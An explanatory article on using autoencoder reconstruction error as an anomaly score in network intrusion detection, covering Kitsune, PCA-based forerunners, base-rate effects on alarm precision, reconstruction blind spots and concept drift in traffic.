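# Reconstruction error as an anomaly score in network intrusion detection: how it fails when traffic changes and when attackers adapt

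## How does a detector turn reconstruction error into an alarm?

A network intrusion detection system (NIDS) is software that watches the traffic on a computer network and raises alarms on suspected attacks. It usually sits where much of the traffic passes, such as the gateway between an office network and the internet, and a human analyst investigates the alarms. Some attacks flood a server until it stops answering, some probe for vulnerable machines, and some intercept what two machines send each other.

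The older way to find attacks is to compare traffic with signatures, which are descriptions of known attacks. Suricata, an open-source NIDS, works this way. A signature seldom fires on innocent traffic, and when it fires the analyst knows what to look for, but it cannot match an attack that nobody has described yet. *Autoencoder-Based Anomaly Detection in Networks* (Kaplan, Späth and Helm, 2025) gives the example of the October 2016 attack on Dyn, a company that helped browsers find the addresses of websites. Malware named Mirai had taken over large numbers of cameras and video recorders, which swamped Dyn with requests. Signature systems missed the early signs because the traffic matched none of their signatures.

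In anomaly detection, the operator builds a model of normal traffic on the network, and the system raises an alarm on anything that fits the model badly. This requires no list of known attacks, so in principle it can find new ones. The drawback is that unusual traffic is often harmless, and a new backup job can fit the model worse than a careful intruder's traffic does.

### From packets to a score

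A model needs numbers, so the software first turns packets into features. Many detectors work on flows. A flow summarises the packets of one connection between two machines as a row of features such as duration and bytes sent. Some features are words, such as the protocol, which can be TCP, UDP or ICMP. The software usually replaces that feature with three numeric ones, so that TCP becomes 1, 0, 0 and UDP becomes 0, 1, 0. It also rescales the features, often to run from 0 to 1, because otherwise a byte count in the millions would outweigh the other features.

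The operator then trains a model on traffic they presume to be normal. The model is typically an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it from the compressed form. The narrow middle layer keeps the network from copying each input to its output, which it could do with enough capacity, and forces it to learn regularities, such as that long connections tend to carry more bytes. Researchers call this self-supervised training because the task comes from the data itself, so nobody has to label attacks.

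After training, the detector rebuilds each new flow and measures how far the result is from the original. For a flow x with n features and its rebuilt version x̂, the usual reconstruction error is the mean squared error:

error(x) = (1/n) × [(x₁ − x̂₁)² + (x₂ − x̂₂)² + … + (xₙ − x̂ₙ)²]

Suppose a flow has three features with the values 0.20, 0.50 and 0.10, and the autoencoder returns 0.22, 0.47 and 0.10. The squared differences are 0.0004, 0.0009 and 0, and their mean, the reconstruction error, is about 0.0004. Another flow differs only in its second feature, which is 0.95, a value absent from the training data. The autoencoder returns 0.25, 0.55 and 0.12. The error is now about 0.054, more than a hundred times larger, and nearly all of it comes from the second feature. With a hundred features instead of three, that feature's squared difference would add only 0.0016 to the mean.

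The reconstruction error serves as the flow's anomaly score, and the detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. One way to set the threshold is to score a batch of known normal traffic and choose a high percentile of those scores. At the 95th percentile, 5% of the normal scores fall above the threshold, so the operator has set the false positive rate, the share of normal traffic that raises an alarm, to 5% in advance. The rate stays at 5% as long as later traffic looks like that batch.

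### A forerunner from 2004

The idea is older than its neural version. In *Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies* (2004), Lakhina, Crovella and Diot scored traffic by what a statistical summary left unexplained. They measured the traffic volume on every link of a large backbone network (41 or 49 links, depending on the network) in ten-minute steps over a week. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which data vary most. Daily rhythms dominate such data, and three or four directions captured the vast majority of the variation.

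They called the space spanned by the first four directions normal. If the columns of a matrix P hold those directions, and y is the list of link volumes at one moment (after subtracting each link's average), then PPᵀy is the part of y that lies in the normal space and y − PPᵀy is the remainder. The score is the squared length of the remainder, which is reconstruction error under another name, and a statistical formula gives the threshold for a chosen confidence level. Bouman and Heskes (2025) recount in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* that an autoencoder with only linear layers, trained to its optimum, learns the same space as principal component analysis.

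At 99.9% confidence, the method detected all nine large volume spikes in one week of traffic from the carrier Sprint's European network, with one false alarm in 999 normal time steps. It detected 7 of 11 in another Sprint week with no false alarms, and 5 of 6 on Abilene, an American research network, with ten false alarms. These counts depend on a second statistical method to identify the real spikes, and Lakhina and colleagues thought some of the "false" alarms were probably true. They also noted that the method cannot detect a spike that lies wholly inside the normal space, because it leaves no remainder. They judged such an exact fit very unlikely, though they expected anomalies in highly variable flows to be harder to detect.

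Ringberg, Soule and colleagues (2007), in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, ran the method's original code on a week of data from two research networks. Small changes in the number of directions counted as normal changed the false positive rate by a factor of three or more. They also found that a large enough anomaly could shift the normal space towards itself, which left one very large event on the European network Geant largely undetected.

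### Kitsune

Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues (2018) designed Kitsune, the best-known neural detector of this kind, to run on hardware as modest as a home router. It scores each packet rather than each flow and keeps at most one packet in memory at a time.

A single packet gives little evidence of whether it is part of an attack. A request to open a connection may come from a visitor to a website or be one of a million identical requests meant to overwhelm the site. So Kitsune describes each packet by the recent traffic from the same sender, between that sender and receiver, and between the two particular programs involved. For each of these, it tracks statistics such as the average packet size, how much the size varies, the packet rate and the gaps between arrivals.

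Storing all the recent packets would take too much memory, so Kitsune keeps running totals in which older packets count for less. For a stream of packet sizes, it stores a weight w (roughly the number of recent packets), the sum of the sizes, and the sum of their squares. When a packet arrives t seconds after the last one, Kitsune multiplies all three by 2^(−λt) and then adds the new packet. A larger λ discounts old packets faster. The mean is the sum divided by w, and the standard deviation can be computed from all three totals. Five values of λ give five windows, from about a tenth of a second to a minute. Kitsune computes 23 statistics per window, which makes 115 features.

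Kitsune divides its 115 features among several small autoencoders, mainly for speed. It measures how strongly each pair of features moves together in an early stretch of traffic, then clusters correlated features into groups no larger than a set size m. Each group gets its own autoencoder with a single middle layer about three quarters as wide as its input. On a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, 35 small autoencoders processed about 5,400 packets a second, compared with about 1,000 for one large autoencoder.

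Kitsune combines the several dozen errors for each packet by feeding them to a final autoencoder, which has learned in training what combinations of errors the small autoencoders normally produce. If two errors usually rise and fall together and suddenly do not, the mismatch counts as unusual even when neither error is large. The final autoencoder's own root mean squared error is the packet's anomaly score. The simplest threshold that Mirsky and colleagues describe is the highest score seen in training, which the user can multiply by a factor to make the detector less sensitive.

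They tested it on nine recorded attacks. Eight took place on a network of surveillance cameras, and the ninth was a Mirai infection on a Wi-Fi network of household gadgets and PCs. For most recordings they trained on the first million packets and scored the rest.

Reading the results takes two measures. Recall is the share of attacks (here, attack packets) that raise an alarm, and it depends on where the threshold sits. AUC does not depend on any threshold. It is the probability that a random attack packet scores higher than a random normal one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, and a value under 0.5 means that the ranking is reversed. These are the figures Mirsky and colleagues reported for groups of up to ten features, with the recall measured at a false positive rate of 0.1%:

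| Attack | AUC | Recall at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Random commands sent to camera web servers (fuzzing) | 1.00 | 99.5% |
| Flood of device announcements (SSDP) | 1.00 | 99.9% |
| Mirai infection | 1.00 | 99.7% |
| Flood of encryption requests (SSL renegotiation) | 0.97 | 2.5% |
| Flood of connection requests (SYN) | 0.95 | 25% |
| Scan for machines and their operating systems | 0.95 | 1% |
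| Physical wiretap on a cable | 0.88 | 0.1% |
| Fake video injected into a camera stream | 0.85 | 1% |
| Interception by forged local addresses (ARP) | 0.58 | under 0.1% |

These were good results for 2018 on such small hardware. With one feature per autoencoder (m = 1), the ARP figure rose to 0.79, and Kitsune then had a higher AUC on all nine attacks than the two other detectors that learn packet by packet. It performed about as well as a Gaussian mixture model, a classical statistical method that could go through the whole training set repeatedly. Suricata, loaded with 13,465 signatures, scored about 0.5 on eight of the nine attacks.

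Kitsune's AUC on the scan is 0.95, but at a strict threshold it caught one scan packet in a hundred. AUC averages over every possible threshold, including many that no operator could use. Mirsky and colleagues also found the 0.1% point from the scores of the test traffic, which an operator doesn't have before an attack. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) lists setting thresholds on test data among ten common pitfalls in the field.

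Arp and colleagues also returned to the Mirai recording, one of the three near-perfect rows, and tried a rule with a single feature: count the packets in each ten-second window and flag counts outside the usual range. The rule reached an AUC of 0.998, against 0.968 for Kitsune in their rerun. At a 0.1% false positive rate, it caught 99.6% of the attack packets, while Kitsune caught 88.2%. The attack generates very heavy traffic in that recording, and the normal traffic seems to stop when the attack begins. Arp and colleagues note that Kitsune may well detect other attacks. Still, the Mirai result is weak evidence that a detector needs 115 features and a stack of autoencoders. Kitsune does less well on data from other networks.

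### What the score takes for granted

Reconstruction error measures how well a model rebuilds something. To treat it as a sign of attack, an operator has to assume three things.

One condition is that the training traffic is clean and representative. If an intruder is already on the network when training starts, the model learns the intruder's traffic as normal. Mirsky and colleagues acknowledge that Kitsune treats all traffic as harmless during training, so an attacker who is already present may escape detection. They suggest running a signature system alongside it. Clean traffic can still be unrepresentative. A model trained from Monday to Thursday has not seen the weekend, so anything that runs only on Sundays will look anomalous to it.

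Another assumption is that normal traffic stays the same. Once Kitsune leaves training mode, it stops updating its parameters, including the minimum and maximum of each feature that it uses for rescaling. The threshold is also fixed. If people start using a new video service, reconstruction errors go up, and an operator who planned for false alarms on 5% of normal traffic may get them on 20%.

The last assumption is that attacks reconstruct badly. Training doesn't enforce this, because the autoencoder never sees an attack and so is never penalised for reconstructing one well. Mirsky and colleagues expect input unlike the training data to produce a high error. It often does, but Bouman and Heskes prove that linear autoencoders perfectly reconstruct some points arbitrarily far from the training data.

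### How many alarms are real

Even when all three conditions hold, most alarms can be false because malicious flows are rare. Suppose a network has 1,000,000 flows a day, of which 100 are malicious, and the detector catches 90 of them. If its threshold is the 95th percentile of normal scores, 5% of the 999,900 normal flows, or 49,995, also raise alarms. The analyst gets 50,085 alarms a day, of which 90, or about 0.2%, are real.

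The detector's precision is the share of its alarms that are real attacks, and its recall is 90%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is low if either one is low, and here it is 0.004. The AUC would still be high. It is the area under the curve that plots recall against false positive rate for every threshold, and this detector's curve passes through 90% recall at 5% false positives. Joining that point to the two ends of the curve with straight lines already gives an area of 0.925.

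Precision depends heavily on how common attacks are. If the same detector, with the same threshold, is tested on a million flows of which half are malicious, it catches 450,000 attacks and raises 25,000 false alarms. Its precision is then 95% and its F1 score is 0.92, although the detector has not improved. Kaplan and colleagues collect published F1 scores on four public datasets, and those for neural models range from 0.83 to 0.99. Without knowing the share of attacks in each test set, an operator can learn almost nothing from these scores about how many alarms to expect in normal use.

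Raising the threshold to the 99.9th percentile cuts false alarms to about 1,000 a day. If the detector still caught its 90 attacks, which is optimistic, about 8% of alarms would be real. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) calculates how low the false alarm rate must be at a small site with 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. With one false alarm per 100,000 records, two thirds of alarms are real if the detection rate is perfect, and 58% are real at a more realistic detection rate of 70%. With one false alarm per 1,000 records, only about 2% are real even with perfect detection, and Axelsson expected that nobody would bother to respond to alarms at that point.

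Detectors were still far from that mark two decades later. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) puts most machine-learning detectors at around one false alarm per hundred normal events, with a rare exception reaching one per thousand. On the example network, one per hundred is about 10,000 false alarms a day.

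## Why can a model reconstruct an attack it has never seen?

Training never penalises an autoencoder for reconstructing an attack well, so the score of an unfamiliar flow depends on how weights tuned for other inputs happen to handle it. Often the network reconstructs the flow badly and the detector raises an alarm. Sometimes it reconstructs the flow well, and this can happen even when the training data is clean, the traffic is stable and the attacker makes no effort to hide.

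### Zero error far from the training data

Suppose each flow has two features, packets sent and packets received, both in hundreds, and that in normal traffic the two are always nearly equal and lie between 0 and 2. When plotted, normal flows then cluster along the diagonal. An autoencoder whose compressed layer holds a single number can store the average of the two features and return it twice as the reconstruction. The flow (1, 1.2) has an average of 1.1 and comes back as (1.1, 1.1). Each feature is off by 0.1, so the mean squared error is 0.01.

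Both features of the flow (100, 100) are fifty times the largest normal value. Their average is 100, so the autoencoder returns (100, 100) and the error is 0. For any flow (x₁, x₂), the error is ((x₁ − x₂)/2)², which depends on the gap between the features and not on their size.

| Flow | Compressed | Rebuilt | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.2) | 1.1 | (1.1, 1.1) | 0.01 |
| (2, 0.5) | 1.25 | (1.25, 1.25) | 0.56 |
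| (100, 100.2) | 100.1 | (100.1, 100.1) | 0.01 |
| (100, 100) | 100 | (100, 100) | 0 |

The flow (2, 0.5) gets the highest score, although neither of its values is unusual on its own. The model detects broken relationships between features well, but it doesn't measure how far a flow lies from the others.

Bouman and Heskes use this diagonal dataset to illustrate a general proof, which starts from principal component analysis. In the notation of the 2004 method, the rebuilt version of a point a is PPᵀa. Any point on the learned plane has the form a = Pc, where c holds its coordinates on the plane. The columns of P are perpendicular and have length one, so PᵀP is the identity matrix. Hence PPᵀa = PPᵀPc = Pc = a, and the error is zero whatever the size of c. A point that starts at the outer edge of the training points' projections on the plane and moves outwards along it can therefore get as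 far as one likes from every training point while its error stays at zero.

A linear autoencoder at its optimum does the same thing. Its encoder applies the same directions mixed by some invertible matrix C, and its decoder applies C⁻¹ before applying the directions again, so the two matrices cancel and leave PPᵀ. Adding constant offsets to the layers doesn't change this, because their best values only subtract the average of the data and add it back.

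The proof also helps explain why the score works as often as it does. With n features and d learned directions, when a point on the plane moves in a random direction, on average (n − d)/n of the squared distance it moves becomes reconstruction error. For 77 features and 8 directions, that is about 90%. But attacks do not move traffic in random directions. Packets, bytes and duration tend to rise together in normal traffic, and an attack that raises all three in the usual proportions moves along the plane.

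### What happens in nonlinear networks

Practical detectors are nonlinear, and most use ReLU units, which pass a positive number through unchanged and replace a negative one with 0. Bouman and Heskes argue that as an input moves out past the training data, it may reach a point after which no more units switch on or off. Beyond that point the network acts as one fixed linear map, and the proof applies again, at least roughly.

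In experiments on small synthetic datasets with two features, the normal points formed one cluster, two clusters or a noisy curve. Autoencoders with ReLU units had regions of near-perfect reconstruction that stretched well outside the single cluster and the curve. For the single cluster, the error in these regions was lower than in much of the area the normal points occupied. The regions did not always extend indefinitely, because the encoder and decoder matched imperfectly. With two clusters, the autoencoders also reconstructed points well in part of the empty space between the clusters.

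Sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large inputs, did better. With one cluster of data, the low-error area ended about where the data did. With two clusters, a strip of low error remained between them, and many points in that strip would score lower than real normal points. But sigmoid units make deep networks harder to train.

Traffic detectors differ in whether their output is bounded. The autoencoder that Lewandowski and Paffenroth (2023) trained on flow records in *Autoencoder Feature Residuals for Network Intrusion Detection* has ReLU hidden units and an unbounded output. The one in *A Case Study on Using Deep Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (2019) ends in a sigmoid layer, which can only return values between 0 and 1. If the training data spans that range, a flow with a feature value of 50 gets a very large error. Bounding the output therefore prevents the most extreme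 form of the failure, in which the model reconstructs points far outside the training range, but it does not help with attacks whose features each stay within their normal range.

Bouman and Heskes then moved to MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They trained an autoencoder on the digits 4, 5 and 7, compressing each image to two numbers. To look for unfamiliar images that the network would still reconstruct well, they decoded points from across the compressed space into images and measured the reconstruction error of each. One of these images shared features with the training digits but looked like none of them. Its error was 0.014, while the lowest error of any training image was 8.47. In a network trained on 0 and 1, a point between the two classes decoded to a blend of the digits with an error of 0.022, while the lowest error for a real digit was 1.61.

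These images came from a deliberate search of the network's compressed space, so they show that blind spots exist but not how often naturally occurring anomalies fall into them. In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) partly address this by repeating the experiment with real digits as the anomalies. The original network reached an AUC of 0.866. With a compressed layer of nine numbers, an 8 produced a large error but a 1 produced a small one, although the network was trained on neither.

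Some unexpected low errors are correct. Near the edge of the class of 1s, Bouman and Heskes found a low-error area containing slanted 1s, which a user would want the model to accept. The blind spots also appeared and disappeared depending on the random starting weights, the choice of digits and even the number of passes through the training data. Bouman and Heskes advise users to search a trained model for them. A simple grid is enough when the model compresses its input to two numbers, but for larger layers the search becomes an optimisation problem, and blind spots may exist even if it finds none.

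### Competing explanations

Researchers have proposed several causes, and each points to a different remedy.

One reason is that a network whose compressed layer is too large can copy its input, so it rebuilds attacks as well as anything else. Cai, Chen and Cheng argued in 2024 that a small enough compressed layer prevents this. Hiding parts of the input during scoring is another way to stop it. They are right about copying, but blind spots can appear without it. The compressed layer in the MNIST experiment held only two numbers, too few to copy a digit image, and the model still had blind spots. Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, also found networks that rebuilt outliers without copying their input.

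Making the compressed layer smaller can also make detection worse. When Yamaç and colleagues widened it from two numbers to nine, the AUC rose from 0.866 to 0.893. They write that a layer with too much capacity can reconstruct inputs that fall between the kinds of normal data, while one with too little loses what is particular to each kind, so normal inputs get high anomaly scores too. *DASVDD* (2021) reports that, on image data, sizes from 32 to 2,048 made little difference to a method that also constrains the compressed layer.

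Another explanation is that normal and anomalous inputs share simple parts. *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of short edges in images. A network trained only on 5s can rebuild a 9 because it has learned to draw strokes, which also make up a 9. Anomalies made of even simpler parts can score lower than normal data. Yamaç and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on sharp photographs and tested it on blurred ones. Its mean squared error was roughly nine times lower under strong blur, because there was less detail to rebuild. The AUC averaged 0.133 over seven blur tests, meaning that blurred photographs usually had lower errors than sharp ones.

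It is uncertain how far these image results apply to network traffic. Neighbouring pixels form edges and strokes, and the networks in these experiments use layers designed to find them. The columns of a flow record have no such neighbourhoods. But flows do share other simple parts, since a malicious connection and a harmless one can use the same protocol, packet sizes and opening exchange.

A third possible cause, which the strip between two clusters suggests, is that the model also reconstructs data in the gaps between groups of normal data. This seems likely to matter for networks, where web browsing, backups and video calls form separate groups and a flow that mixes properties of two of them may fall in between. The last possible cause is that the training data contained anomalies, which is called poisoning when an attacker puts them there on purpose.

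Some attacks get a low reconstruction error, regardless of the autoencoder's design, because their measured features are close to those of normal traffic. A login with a stolen password, for example, may produce a flow much like that of any other login. An autoencoder that works correctly will reconstruct such a flow well, and no change to the autoencoder will raise the flow's score without also raising the scores of harmless logins.

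### What studies of traffic found

The autoencoder in the 2019 case study was trained on the harmless traffic in CIC-IDS2017, a public dataset that combines five days of simulated office traffic with staged attacks. It had a low false positive rate but missed 76.7% of the attacks.

Song, Hyun and Cheong (2021), in *Analysis of Autoencoders for Network Intrusion Detection*, varied the architecture systematically. Their first dataset was NSL-KDD, a cleaned-up version of a widely used 1999 collection of connection records. The autoencoders caught about 90% of floods and of scans. The highest average detection rate at any layer size was 38% for attempts to gain access from a remote machine and 65% for attempts by ordinary users to gain administrator rights. They conclude that anomaly detection is unsuitable for these two kinds of attack.

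Their data suggest that the model and the features both contribute to the missed attacks. When the model compressed each input to three numbers, the remote-access attacks split into two groups. The detector caught one group, whose errors were about four standard deviations above the average for normal traffic. The other group's errors were only about one standard deviation above it, within the range of normal traffic. When the model compressed each input to one number, most of the attacks' errors fell below the threshold. Whether the detector catches some of these attacks therefore depends on the size of the compressed layer, while others were missed even at the size that worked best overall.

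No bottleneck size was best on every dataset. On NSL-KDD, the best size was three or four numbers for two of the three neural network layouts and nine for the third. On IoTID20, a smart home dataset, the best sizes were 14 and 28, although nine did almost as well as 28. On traffic from five household devices before and after malware infection, size mattered a good deal for two devices and hardly at all for the others. Wider layers helped a little, and extra layers made no clear difference. The detectors for the household devices were over 99% accurate, so reconstruction error can work very well when an attack is conspicuous, such as a hijacked doorbell flooding the network.

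Some of the other scores are less trustworthy. On IoTID20, the average F1 score was 0.97, even though about 31% of normal flows raised alarms. These false alarms barely affected the F1 score because attacks made up about 94% of the test set.

The random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training data, can matter as much as the architecture. Catillo, Pecchia and Villano, in *Successful Intrusion Detection with a Single Deep Autoencoder*, trained the same network with 300 seeds on the harmless traffic from one day of a corrected CIC-IDS2017 and tested it on that day's denial-of-service attacks. The F1 score was often close to 1 and sometimes 0.8 or less. They also found that results changed with the hardware, and that on a graphics processor they changed from run to run even with a fixed seed, because the order of its parallel additions varies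 and rounding errors vary with it. These are five runs with the same data, network, seed and processor:

| Run | Attacks caught | False positive rate | F1 score | Final training error (× 0.0001) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.5% | 0.7% | 0.87 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 75.8% | 1.1% | 0.85 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 99.1% | 1.8% | 0.98 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 98.6% | 1.1% | 0.98 | 1.21 |
| 5 | 49.8% | 1.1% | 0.66 | 1.18 |

Run 5 had the lowest training error and the worst detection. Runs 2, 4 and 5 had the same false positive rate, but the share of attacks they caught ranged from half to nearly all. An operator with only normal traffic to test on could not have told these three detectors apart. Catillo and colleagues suggest that detection varied because the error is averaged over 77 features. Two networks with the same average error can distribute it differently across the features, and one may happen to reconstruct well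 the features that would have revealed an attack.

This casts doubt on the common practice of choosing the compressed layer's size by lowest reconstruction error. *FALCON-C* (2026), a study of traffic in connected-vehicle networks, compared compressed layers of 1 to 49 numbers for an autoencoder with 151 input features. It chose 41 because that size had the lowest error, although there was little gain after 10. Training aims for low error, but low error is weak evidence that a model detects attacks well, and a larger layer also leaves more directions in which an attack can move without raising the score.

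Catillo and colleagues recommend training many networks, testing each on labelled attacks and keeping the best. On their data, compressed layers of six to eight numbers worked best, and the number of layers was not critical. A single plain autoencoder chosen this way reached an F1 score of 0.98. However, the method loses part of the appeal of anomaly detection, because the operator needs examples of attacks and, as they acknowledge, the chosen network may do worse on other types. Song and colleagues also used labelled attacks, both to choose when to stop training and to set the threshold, so their detection rates are probably higher than an operator without labels would get.

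### Repairs to the model

Gong and colleagues restrict the decoder's input by adding a memory, a table of typical compressed patterns that the network learns from normal data. The encoder compresses each input, the network compares the result with every stored pattern, and the decoder reconstructs the input from a weighted mixture of the closest ones. The weights are nonnegative and sum to one, and the network sets very small weights to zero to keep it from reconstructing an anomaly by combining small amounts of many patterns. In the diagonal example, if the stored values lie between 0 and 2, the mixture can't exceed 2, so the flow (100, 100) is reconstructed as at most (2, 2), with an error of at least 98² = 9,604.

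The gains in their tests were modest. Average AUC rose from 0.962 to 0.975 on MNIST, from 0.571 to 0.609 on small colour photographs, and from 0.917 to 0.941 on one set of surveillance videos. In their one network test, which used connection records from 1999, the F1 score rose from 0.934 to 0.964. Following earlier work, they treated the records labelled "attack" as the normal class, so the test measured how well a model trained on attacks picks out ordinary traffic, which is the reverse of intrusion detection.

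The memory adds almost no computing time, but Bouman and Heskes object that it makes the neural network much worse at reconstruction and harder to tune. In real traffic, the poorer reconstruction would probably cause false alarms, since rare but legitimate flows may have no stored pattern close to them.

Density estimation adds a second test without changing the reconstruction. *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (2025) describes one such method, DAGMM, which combines each input's compressed version with measures of its reconstruction error and fits a mixture of bell curves to the result. Its score is high wherever normal data are sparse. This would easily catch (100, 100), whose compressed value of 100 is far from the normal values of 0 to 2. It fails when an anomaly has a low error and also lands among normal data in the compressed space,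 as Bouman and Heskes found that constructed anomalies often do. In the 1999 records test, DAGMM's F1 score was 0.937, against 0.934 for the plain autoencoder. The size of the compressed layer still has to be chosen carefully, because it now affects both the reconstruction and the density estimate.

A more fundamental fix is to change the training objective. Yoon and colleagues treat a low reconstruction error as a high probability. Probabilities over all possible inputs must sum to one, so lowering the error on normal data raises it elsewhere. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) also aims to give inputs a high error wherever training data are rare. Training becomes harder because the sum over all possible inputs has no simple formula, and the software has to estimate it by sampling. Neither method's evidence comes from network traffic.

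Yamaç and colleagues instead distort normal samples during training, rewarding the network for returning the clean original and penalising it for returning the distorted version. Together with other changes, this raised the AUC on the digits task from 0.893 to 0.929. Their guarantee covers only samples close to the distortions they generate. Blur and noise are obvious distortions for photographs, but a designer of traffic detectors would have to decide what counts as a plausible distortion of a flow. The detector could still miss attacks of other kinds.

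Instead of averaging the network's reconstruction errors across features, Lewandowski and Paffenroth pass the separate errors to a second network that classifies flows as harmless or malicious. Averaging can hide differences between flows. If one flow is off by 0.1 on each of four features and another is off by 0.2 on one feature and exact on the other three, both have a mean squared error of 0.01, so no threshold on that mean can separate them. On four datasets with a rich set of features, using the errors in place of the original features made little practical difference. With a sparser set of features, the F1 score rose from 0.780 to 0.814 on one dataset and from 0.958 to 0.974 on another.

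Those comparisons show that the errors hold at least as much usable information as the features, but the second network has to be trained on labelled attacks, and in these four tests the training and test data contained the same kinds of attack. Keeping the errors separate also can't recover information they never contained. For (100, 100), both errors are zero, so a classifier would also need the original features to detect anything unusual.

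## What happens to the score when normal traffic changes?

Reconstruction error can miss attacks even on a network that never changes, and real networks change often. An administrator may move the mail server, or a software update may make every laptop contact the vendor's servers twice as often. An autoencoder trained on March traffic still scores September traffic by how well it fits March's patterns.

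### Kinds of drift

Researchers call this concept drift. In the definition given by Yoon, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Model Pooling for Online Deep Anomaly Detection*, drift occurs when the joint probability of the data x and their labels y changes from one moment to the next. In intrusion detection the label is "normal" or "attack", so the probability of seeing a given flow x is

P(x) = (1 − π) × P(x | normal) + π × P(x | attack)

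where π is the share of attacks in the traffic. Benign drift changes P(x | normal). When attackers switch tools or targets, P(x | attack) changes. The share π can change by itself, for example when a known kind of scan becomes more frequent. That leaves the false positive rate and the recall as they were and alters only the precision, as in the earlier example of one detector on two mixes of traffic.

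*Learn to Adapt* (2022), a paper on drift in security data, distinguishes two kinds of change. Changes in the features or in the mix of labels leave a learned decision rule valid, while changes in which inputs count as malicious do not. This distinction suits a classifier that has learned to tell attacks from normal traffic. An autoencoder has learned only what was common, so the first kind of change can still cause false alarms. For example, the first flow from a new video service is harmless and the correct decision rule hasn't changed, but the flow's reconstruction error may be high enough to raise an alarm.

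Drift also differs in how it unfolds over time. It is sudden if a company switches to the new service overnight, and gradual if departments move over one at a time while the rest keep the old one. It is incremental if a single pattern changes slowly, as when nightly backups grow a little every week. It is recurring if an old pattern returns. *Detecting Zero-Day Attacks under Concept Drift* (De Paola, Drago and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of staff or students who switch to remote work or study during a pandemic and later return in person.

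### How a fixed threshold fails

Suppose that reconstruction errors, measured in thousandths, follow bell curves. In training, normal traffic has a mean error of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, and the threshold is the 95th percentile of those errors, about 7.3. Attacks have a mean error of 20 and a standard deviation of 4. The operator never changes the model or the threshold, but normal errors may later rise to a mean of 8, or attack errors may fall to a mean of 5 with a standard deviation of 2.

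| What has changed | False positive rate | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 99.9% | 1.00 |
| Normal traffic | 64% | 99.9% | 1.00 |
| Attacks | 5% | 13% | 0.64 |
| Both | 64% | 13% | 0.14 |

When only normal traffic changes, the detector raises too many false alarms to be useful, but the AUC hardly changes because attacks still score higher than nearly all normal flows. Raising the threshold would fix this. When attacks come to resemble the old normal traffic, the false alarm rate stays at 5% and the operator gets no warning that recall has collapsed. When both change, normal flows score higher than attacks, so no threshold works.

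A threshold can become outdated while the AUC stays high. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) trained a classifier on three months of malware file data and tested it on each later month. The AUC never fell below 0.9986, but a threshold set for 0.1% false positives produced 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. Malware from families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's samples, and the classifier caught 70–96% of it, compared with 97–99% for known families. These results support monitoring the alarm rate as well as the AUC.

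De Paola and colleagues measured the effect of changing traffic on an autoencoder trained once on traffic from IoT-23, a public collection recorded from household devices and from devices infected with malware. They set the threshold at the mean training error plus two standard deviations, expecting 5% false positives, but the detector flagged 23.4% of harmless traffic. Drift may not explain the whole excess, because the data windows in their experiments held only 150 to 500 records, which could easily miss some kinds of normal traffic. Two versions that retrained when the traffic changed had false positive rates of 7% and 8%, but they missed more attacks.

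*Navigating the Latent Manifold* (Zha, Kang and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes shifts in harmless traffic, sometimes subtle, as a common cause of sharp rises in false alarms. *Anomaly Detection in the Open World* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested a detector that learns to predict the next entry in a supercomputer's system logs. Without updates, it missed 135, 34 and 39 anomalies over three successive test periods and raised 2,404, 903 and 6,585 false alarms. The order of the log messages had changed, new types of message had appeared and others had disappeared.

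A detector trained only on normal data learns nothing about attacks, so it has no such knowledge to become outdated. In that sense it is immune to drift in attacks, as Han and colleagues claim. But its recall can still change when attacks change, because recall depends on how badly the model reconstructs them.

If the threshold is a percentile of the current traffic's scores, the detector flags the same share of samples whether or not there is an attack. In *Collaborative Zone-Adaptive Zero-Day Intrusion Detection for IoBT* (2026), a study of networks of military devices, a 95th-percentile threshold flagged 18,735 of 374,695 samples, or 5%. With no attack, all of those alarms would be false, and during a flood that made up half of the traffic, the detector could catch at most a tenth of the attack. The study also warns that under drift the errors can form several peaks, with attacks mixed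 in among the normal samples instead of separate from them in the tail. Its remedy is to cluster the errors into a low group and a high group and put the threshold between them, but clustering into two groups always produces a high group, even when there are no attacks.

### Ten years of traffic at Kyoto University

Most public intrusion datasets cover a few days or weeks, too short a time for natural drift. *AnoShift* (Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues, 2022) measures drift over years using Kyoto-2006+, a collection of 806 million connection records from November 2006 to December 2015. The attack traffic comes from 348 honeypots at Kyoto University, which are machines set up to attract attackers. Honeypots start no connections of their own, so nearly everything that reaches them is unsolicited, and the dataset's creators treat it as malicious. The normal traffic comes from a separate server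 that handled mail and address lookups for one domain.

Dragoi and colleagues sampled 25,000 normal records from each month of 2006–2010 for training. They tested on other records from 2006–2010 and on records from 2011–2013 and 2014–2015, keeping each year's original ratio of attacks to normal traffic. Each record has 14 features, such as the service, the duration and the share of recent connections that failed in a particular way. They replaced the duration and the two byte counts with bins, each about 10% wider than the one below it.

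The study tested eleven detectors that learn without attack labels, including an autoencoder and a small masked language model that treats each record as a sentence of 14 words. In training, the software hides 15% of the values, about two per record, and the model learns to predict them from the rest. To score a record, the software repeats the hiding ten times and averages one minus the probability that the model gives to the true value of each hidden entry. This score is similar to reconstruction error, but the model has to predict hidden values instead of passing the record through a narrow middle layer.

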